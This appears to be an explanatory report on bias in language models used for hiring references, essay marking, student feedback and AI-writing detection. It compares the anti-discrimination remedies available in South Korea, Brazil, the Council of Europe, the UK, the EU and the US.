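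Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which may seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights. The category includes systems that make or significantly influence decisions on hiring, loans or medical care. A company must check before launch whether its system qualifies, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If it does, the company must manage the system's risks, prepare to explain its results, arrange human oversight and keep records. Companies are advised to examine whether a system is biased against particular groups, but the act sets no test for such bias.

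An employer may be able to avoid these duties, because they apply to companies that develop and supply AI, or that use another company's AI to provide a product or service. 이 points out that using AI for internal work does not by itself bring a company under the act. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a resulting problem, which is that a bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it supplies its customers with loans, not AI, and so does not have to tell them about the software (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

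An employer that built its own CV ranker could argue the same. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out. If that reading prevailed, the act would regulate a small company that sells a CV ranker but not a large employer that builds one for itself, even though applicants face the same risk from both. The EU AI Act avoids this gap by treating a company that builds a system for its own use as a provider.

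Kang also found it unclear which personnel decisions other than hiring count as high-impact, and how much an AI score must influence a recruiter before the system qualifies. In July, when amendments to the act took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported similar doubts in industry. The amendments covered other subjects, such as the purchase of AI by public institutions.

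Fines under the act cannot exceed 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. The grace period was therefore still running in early December 2026. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, considers this emphasis on guidance over punishment a useful example for other countries. AWS sells AI services, so it has an interest in lenient enforcement. Still, a grace period is reasonable while lawyers disagree about whom the act covers.

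The lack of compensation for victims is a more lasting weakness. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said at the November seminar that the act does not adequately address compensation, 김 reports. The government also published national AI ethics principles in August 2026, but experts criticised them for lacking legal force and specific standards (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

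South Korea's older equal employment law would help a woman rejected by a biased CV ranker more than the AI Basic Act would. It prohibits direct and indirect sex discrimination in recruitment and puts the burden of proof on the employer. Separate laws cover age and disability, but the country had no general equality act when the AI Basic Act took effect. Someone rejected because of ethnicity can complain to the National Human Rights Commission, which can investigate but only recommend a remedy.

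### Brazil's AI bill and existing data protection law

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill would protect people affected by an AI system from unlawful or abusive discrimination and give them a right to have discriminatory bias, direct or indirect, corrected. These rights would apply whatever the system's purpose, so the bill could cover a general chatbot, which mostly falls outside the EU AI Act's bias duties.

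The bill also adopts the EU's concept of high-risk uses and counts recruitment as one. A rejected applicant could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Companies would have to assess how their systems affect people's rights. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate enforcement with other regulators. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation.

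The Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and made the bill's progress depend on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). On 5 November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described it as a bill before the Chamber. If the deputies change the text, it must return to the Senate, so the provisions on discrimination may change.

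A separate consumer bill would require audits for algorithmic discrimination and give people a right to human review of automated decisions. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Mann's headline, *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (2026), is premature because one committee's approval does not make a bill law. The audits might also do little for job applicants, who are not an employer's consumers.

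Existing Brazilian law covers part of the problem. A 1995 statute prohibits discriminatory practices in access to employment. The country's data protection law forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. It also lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, though the reviewer does not have to be human.

If a company cites trade secrets in refusing to explain such a decision, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. An audit could give an applicant the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get, since a regulator can examine how the software treated everyone. No ANPD audit of a hiring tool appears to be publicly known.

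### What the Council of Europe's convention asks on equality

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers language models because its definition of an AI system includes systems that generate content. It places duties on states, which must carry them out through their own laws.

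Article 10 of the Council of Europe text (2024) requires states to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that activities involving AI respect equality and existing bans on discrimination. States must also adopt or maintain measures to overcome inequalities and reach "fair, just and equitable" outcomes, consistent with their human rights obligations.

The second duty is more ambitious. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, states should address structural and historical inequalities as well as forbid unjustified unequal treatment. The report lists ways bias can enter a system, including developers' stereotypes, unrepresentative training data and people's misplaced trust in a machine's output, but it lets each state choose its measures. The UK could argue that the Equality Act already satisfies most of Article 10, since a state may comply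 by maintaining existing laws.

The treaty is also weaker for private companies than for public authorities. A state must apply it to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the state can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, regretted that the final text did not ensure that private companies' activities would be fully consistent with human rights. Most employers and nearly all chatbot developers are private, so the treaty's effect on discriminatory outputs depends largely on which option each state chooses.

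Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, including its postponed duties on hiring systems.

The convention is not in force. According to the website of Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatures, but by 23 October 2026 only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified the treaty. It therefore cannot take effect before February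 2027. The UK and Canada have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and South Korea and Brazil have not signed.

If the treaty takes effect, states will have to provide remedies under their own law, set up independent oversight and report on their progress to a conference of the parties. The treaty itself will not let a victim sue a company directly.

### The weaker reference letter in the four countries

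Suppose a university research assistant applies for a job at a company. Her professor asks a chatbot for a reference and signs the draft unchanged. The letter calls her "warm" and "supportive", while the letter for a man with the same record calls him a "leader".

She has the best chance in Britain. The Equality Act forbids an employer to subject a worker to a "detriment" because of her sex, and the protection continues after she leaves. In *Shamoon* (2003), the House of Lords held that a detriment does not require financial loss, and that it is enough if a reasonable worker might feel disadvantaged. The letter could therefore be unlawful even if she got the job, which removes one of the main difficulties in applying equality law to reference letters.

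The university's best defence is that the professor never thought about her sex. In *Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a colleague's biased report does not discriminate directly, and that the victim must base her claim on the colleague's conduct. A chatbot is not a person whose conduct the law can judge, so a tribunal might find that nobody discriminated directly, though no tribunal is known to have decided this.

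A claim of indirect discrimination would avoid the problem. She could argue that drafting references with the chatbot, a practice that applies to everyone, disadvantages women. The university would struggle to justify it, because professors could edit the drafts or leave the candidate's name and sex out of the prompt. If the university is a public body and gave its professors the chatbot without considering whether it was biased, it may also have breached the public sector equality duty.

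Ontario's human rights code could lead to a similar result, since it covers employment broadly and does not require intent. She would have to show that the letter had an adverse impact and that her sex was a factor. *Bombardier* (2015), a Supreme Court case from Quebec, shows how hard the second point can be to prove. The company had refused to train a pilot of Pakistani origin because US authorities considered him a security threat. He lost because general evidence of profiling in the US did not show that his ethnicity had influenced the decision about him.

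By the same reasoning, a study showing that chatbots write weaker letters for women might not be enough. She would need to run the professor's prompt many times with her name and with a man's. But the court warned that a company cannot blindly follow someone else's discriminatory decision, which suggests the university could not simply blame the software. Ontario's disclosure rule would not help her, because it applies to employers that assess applicants with AI, not to people who write references.

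South Korea's AI Basic Act would do almost nothing about the letter. The chatbot's developer must label its output as AI-generated, but a label does not reveal bias and may disappear when the professor copies the text. The university uses the chatbot internally, so it probably has no duties under the act, and drafting a letter is unlikely to count as a high-impact use. The equal employment law covers an employer's own decisions, such as recruitment, pay and promotion, and a reference to another employer probably does not fit any of them.

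Brazil's existing law is also uncertain. The 1995 statute could apply if the letter limited her access to work, but the ban in data protection law covers only discriminatory purposes, and the professor had none. The right to a review does not apply because a person signed the letter and another person rejected her. The pending bill would fit her case much better because it covers indirect bias and is not limited to high-risk uses. If Congress passed the Senate's text, she could ask for the bias to be corrected without proving that it caused her rejection.

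She would still have to find out what the letter contained. In Britain, data protection law exempts confidential references from a person's right to see her own data, so she could normally get the letter only if the university or the company agreed, or if she sued and a tribunal ordered its disclosure.

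## Language models in schools and universities

Schools and universities use language models to mark essays, write feedback, tutor students and detect AI-written work. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* cites a US survey in which one in four teachers had already used generative AI to assess student work. A biased mark does a student measurable harm, while bias in friendly feedback or tutoring is harder to recognise. A biased detector can lead a school to accuse an honest student of cheating.

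### Marks for dialect and informal English

Researchers test for dialect bias by changing the language of an answer, keeping its content and comparing the marks. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 answers in formal English. They then rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models, instructed not to penalise style or non-standard English, marked every version out of ten.

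Informal essays still lost 1.9 points with LLaMA 3.3 and 1.2 with Qwen 2.5, while essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.9 points. Answers in mathematics and programming lost almost nothing. The penalties for real students could be smaller, because the researchers wrote all the essays, only 20 in total, and a slangy rewrite may weaken an essay's argument as well as its style.

A test on real schoolwork found no penalty for individual grammatical features of African American English. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 mathematics answers from US schools with many Black students. Each answer contained one such feature, as in "they be similar". The researchers replaced it with standard English, and GPT-4o marked both versions from 0 to 4. The average marks differed by 0.02 points, which could easily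 be due to chance. But many of the edited answers still contained other dialect features, so the test could have missed a penalty for the dialect as a whole.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the dialect and told GPT-4o not to penalise it. Marks rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the corrected ones. However, the new prompt no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, which could account for much of the increase.

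Instructions to ignore language errors did not work reliably in a larger test either. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, inserted misspellings, Spanish words or a mixture of Spanish and English into 5,875 US school essays and told GPT-4o to mark only the content. On average, essays lost marks, except those in the weakest quarter, whose marks became erratic. After the researchers replaced some English words with similar Spanish ones, one essay fell from 45 out of 100 to 0 and another rose from 15 to 60. These were extreme cases, and because software inserted the changes, the texts may not resemble what bilingual students write. Still, each student gets an individual mark, so a small average error does not protect individual students from large ones.

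Whether a teacher submits essays together or separately may also affect dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated the dialect versions lower on traits such as intelligence, and the gap generally grew when they were given both versions together. Tweets are not schoolwork, but pasting a whole class's essays into one prompt could lead a model to make the same kind of comparison. Marking each essay in a separate chat would avoid that comparison.

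### Marks by first language, race and sex

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Human examiners had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model gave speakers of four European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

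The model may favour the way Europeans write English, or the European essays may have been better within each broad band. Gayed could not tell which, because the public data include the examiners' bands but not their exact marks.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on about 5,600 essays by US school students for which exact human marks were available. The model guessed each writer's first language and, in a separate session, marked the essay out of six. Among writers whose background it guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. There was almost no difference among the other writers. Recognition may not be the cause, because the essays easiest to recognise as non-native probably contain the most unusual English,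 which could itself make them harder to mark.

Other studies have found less bias or none. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 541 essays by US third- and fourth-graders, many of them still learning English. The models' total marks were about as accurate for English learners as for other pupils. After adjusting for essay quality, the study found a small difference that explained less than 2% of the variation. An older, non-generative scoring program had larger gaps in accuracy. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by sex or language of use in its main analysis of French exam essays.

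The best-known result on race comes from the Educational Testing Service, a US testing company, which had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 anonymised essays. NextShark's *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* reports that GPT-4o marked Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human markers did, and White, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower. But The Hechinger Report notes that human markers gave 732 essays the top score of six, while GPT-4o gave it to only three. Almost never giving a six lowers the average most for the group that earned the most sixes, and Asian American students had the highest scores. The extra 0.2 points may therefore have little to do with race.

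Evidence that language models mark students differently by sex is weaker still. Yang and colleagues found differences close to zero. The clearest penalties in these experiments are for the kind of English a student writes.

### Feedback and tutoring

A model can also treat students differently when told who they are. For *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Tan, Phalen and Demszky asked four models to comment on the same 600 essays by US eighth-graders, changing only a sentence that described the student. The models gave more praise and less criticism to students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female than to those described as White or male. They urged Black students to draw on their experience, corrected Hispanic students' English more often, and gave White students more advice on argument and evidence.

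These comments sound supportive but could do harm, because a student who receives only praise does not learn how to improve. But Tan and colleagues mainly counted words and did not test whether anyone learned less. The effects were weaker and less consistent when they gave the models only a name that suggested race or sex. A teacher who pastes in an essay without details about the student therefore avoids much of the problem, while software that adds a student profile to every prompt may cause it. The study used GPT-4o and older or smaller models and, as Education Week (2026) notes, did not include the newest ones.

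*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* included more recent models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its researchers swapped gendered words in 600 essays, for example changing "he" to "she". In all six models, the feedback changed more when male words became female than the other way round. However, most of those words describe people in the essay rather than its author. When the researchers stated the author's sex, only the GPT and Llama models gave different feedback.

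Human teachers can be biased too. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which teachers expected less of poorer and minority students than of others who performed equally well. A school that replaces a model with a teacher may therefore only exchange one bias for another, though a model is easier to test for bias because testers can run the same essay through it hundreds of times.

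Bias in tutoring depends heavily on the subject and the model. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) measured whether tutoring models differed between students in how they recognised mistakes and gave away answers. Training one model for teaching reduced some of these differences but increased others. Its bias in recognising mathematics mistakes rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on a correlation scale, where the study's threshold for concern was 0.10.

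*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that the most widespread difference in language models' explanations of mathematics and science was by family income. For example, GPT-4o-mini's explanations for richer Indian students were 0.43 school grades more complex than those for poorer ones. Race, caste and sex made no significant difference in most conditions. A simpler explanation could hold back a student who doesn't need it, though it is not always worse. Most discrimination law does not cover differences in treatment based on income.

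### Detectors of AI-written work

A 2023 study found that seven detectors wrongly classed more than half of a set of TOEFL essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by US eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, explains that the misclassified essays had more predictable wording, which detectors of that period often treated as a sign of AI.

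Later tests give a more mixed picture. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, replied that its detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts by non-native writers from before ChatGPT existed. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the texts, and six flagged at least 88%. Those six are useless, but they may not be biased against non-native writers, since the study had no texts by native speakers for comparison.

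When a native speaker edited the texts, one detector's false alarm rate fell from 17% to 8%, but another's rose from 20% to 27%. A student who pays for help with her English cannot know whether that help will make an accusation more or less likely.

Commercial detectors now seem to do much better on text written entirely by people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", though their error rates were higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as errors. Small error rates add up when an applicant submits several texts. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of essays and its errors were independent, about 4% of applicants with four essays would get at least one false flag.

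The risk for non-native speakers may have shifted to those who use AI in permitted ways. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of academic abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Students who write in their own language and translate with AI are especially at risk. More than 96% of AI rewrites evaded both detectors after further processing to make them look human. A school that punishes students solely because a detector flagged their work is therefore likely to punish some who used AI only to translate, while missing others who deliberately disguised their cheating.

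AI detectors also give students no evidence they can check, whereas plagiarism software shows the copied source. Some autistic students worry about false accusations too, but the evidence that detectors misjudge autistic writing is mostly anecdotal.

### Titles VI and IX

US federal law protects students from discrimination mainly through conditions on federal funding, which nearly all public school districts and most universities receive. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal funds. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 forbids sex discrimination in federally funded education. Separate laws protect disabled students.

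Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, but it lets federal agencies write regulations to carry it out. Agencies used this power to prohibit practices with a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a Spanish speaker challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the regulations against discriminatory effects. Lower courts have generally applied the same reasoning to Title IX.

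A student is therefore in a weaker position than Derek Mobley, who can sue Workday over disparate impact because Congress wrote that doctrine into employment law. She would have to prove that the school intended to discriminate, not just that it knew about the effect. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case whose test courts also use under Title VI, the Supreme Court required a decision-maker to have acted "because of" the effect and not merely "in spite of" it. A teacher who uses a chatbot without knowing it is biased does not meet that test.

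Title VI may fit the feedback experiments better. If a school enters each student's race into a feedback tool and the comments differ as a result, the school is arguably treating students differently by race, whatever its motives. A low mark for dialect does more obvious damage but would be harder to challenge.

Only the government can enforce the regulations against discriminatory effects, and it has largely stopped doing so. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Education Department's separate regulations still prohibited discriminatory effects at that point, but Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to give enforcement of such rules low priority. The Education Department also closed seven of the twelve regional branches of its Office for Civil Rights in March 2025, which left fewer staff to investigate complaints.

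The US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights published guidance on discriminatory uses of AI in November 2024. One example was a teacher who relied on an AI-writing detector that wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often than native ones. The guidance explained existing law and created no new duties. Since federal policy changed, a student can hardly count on the office to investigate unequal error rates. The Trump administration's July 2025 letter to schools mainly explains how they may spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring. It tells them to comply with existing law but does not require them to test for bias.

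### Guidance for schools in England, China and Australia

Other governments have written more specific advice for schools, but little of it is binding.

| | Main document | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Department for Education guidance on generative AI | Teachers check AI output, which may be inaccurate or biased, and remain responsible for it | No |
| England | Rules of Ofqual, the exams regulator | Exam boards do not use AI as the only marker | Yes, for exam boards |
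| China | 2025 guidelines on generative AI in primary and secondary schools | Schools use approved tools, and younger pupils do not use open-ended chatbots alone | No |
| Australia | Framework for Generative AI in Schools, agreed by education ministers in 2023 | Schools use AI in ways that minimise unfair discrimination | No |

Ofqual takes the strictest position on marking. In 2024 it stated that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules, partly because of the risk of bias. The exam boards' joint rules require a teacher to decide the mark for coursework that counts towards a qualification, even if the teacher uses AI to help. Neither rule applies to ordinary homework. The Department for Education has published safety standards for AI products in schools, but they concentrate on matters such as harmful content, security and privacy.

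China's guidelines on AI in schools come from an advisory committee of the Ministry of Education. They focus on children's safety, personal data and the risk that pupils will let AI think for them. They are not law, though schools in a state-run system have good reason to follow them. The binding rules on public chatbots do not cover a school's internal use, so no Chinese rule specifically requires a school to check whether its marking software treats a regional dialect fairly.

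Australia's framework deals with discrimination most directly, but it sets no test and leaves each state and school system to decide how to apply it. Students there would have to base a legal claim on general discrimination law.

### A chatbot that marks one dialect half a grade lower

Suppose a teacher has 30 students, ten of whom write in a dialect spoken mostly by one ethnic minority. She assigns an essay arguing a position, and the marking scheme gives no credit for standard English. She pastes the essays into a general chatbot, asks for marks out of 100 and copies the results into her records. The chatbot takes five points off for the dialect, which is half a grade if each grade covers ten points. Siedahmed and colleagues calculate that losing just 0.2 points on each four-point question could also lower an assignment by half a letter grade.

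The student is unlikely to notice, because she sees only her own mark and perhaps a comment about her "expression". The teacher could compare the ten students with the other 20, but marks vary too much for that to work well. If the marks have a standard deviation of ten points, a five-point gap would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. Even a significant gap might have other causes.

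A better test is to rewrite the ten essays in standard English, change nothing else and have the chatbot mark both versions. If the differences in marks between versions have a standard deviation of five points, ten pairs would reveal the bias about 80% of the time. A teacher could do this in an afternoon, and the chatbot's developer could do it on a much larger scale before release. None of the guidance in the table requires either of them to run this test.

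**European Union.** The student could claim indirect discrimination under the national law that implements the Race Equality Directive, which bars the school from discriminating by ethnic origin. She would first have to link the dialect to ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice counted language among the features of an ethnic group in *CHEZ* (2015), but held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that no single feature is enough. A minority dialect with its own history and community might qualify, but a purely regional one, such as Bavarian, probably would not. If she established the link, the school would struggle to justify a penalty that its own marking scheme does not include.

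She could also request some of the evidence. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. By the same reasoning, she could ask for the chatbot's comments on her essay, but not for other students' marks. The AI Act's duties for marking systems do not start until December 2027.

Colorado's 2026 act covers decisions about education from January 2027, but the mark that software gives one essay may not be important enough to count. If the mark kept a student out of an advanced course, she might be entitled to an explanation and a human review. She could not sue under the act, and a court order currently prevents the attorney general from enforcing it. Her other option is the state's general anti-discrimination law, which covers educational institutions, but it appears that no one has tested whether that law applies to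 unintended effects of marking software.

**The wider United States.** *Sandoval* bars private Title VI claims based on discriminatory effect alone, and the equal protection clause also requires intent. A student might instead use the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, which requires public schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers and lets students sue. In 1979, a federal judge applied the act to Black children in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose teachers had not taken account of their dialect when teaching them to read. That decision does not bind other courts, and a lower mark may not count as a language barrier under the act. A student in Illinois might also use a state law, passed after *Sandoval*, that lets people sue local public bodies over discriminatory effects. In most other states, the student's best option would be to ask the teacher or school to re-mark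 the essay.

In England, the Equality Act applies to how a school teaches and assesses its pupils, but not to the content of its curriculum. As in the EU, the student would have to show that the penalty puts a racial group at a disadvantage, but she would not have to explain why the chatbot marks the dialect lower. In *Essop* (2017), nobody knew why older and minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others, and the Supreme Court held that they did not have to establish the reason.

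She would sue the school in the county court, normally within six months. Because the discrimination was unintentional, the judge would have to consider other remedies, such as a declaration that the school broke the law, before awarding damages. If it is a state school, she could also rely on the public sector equality duty.
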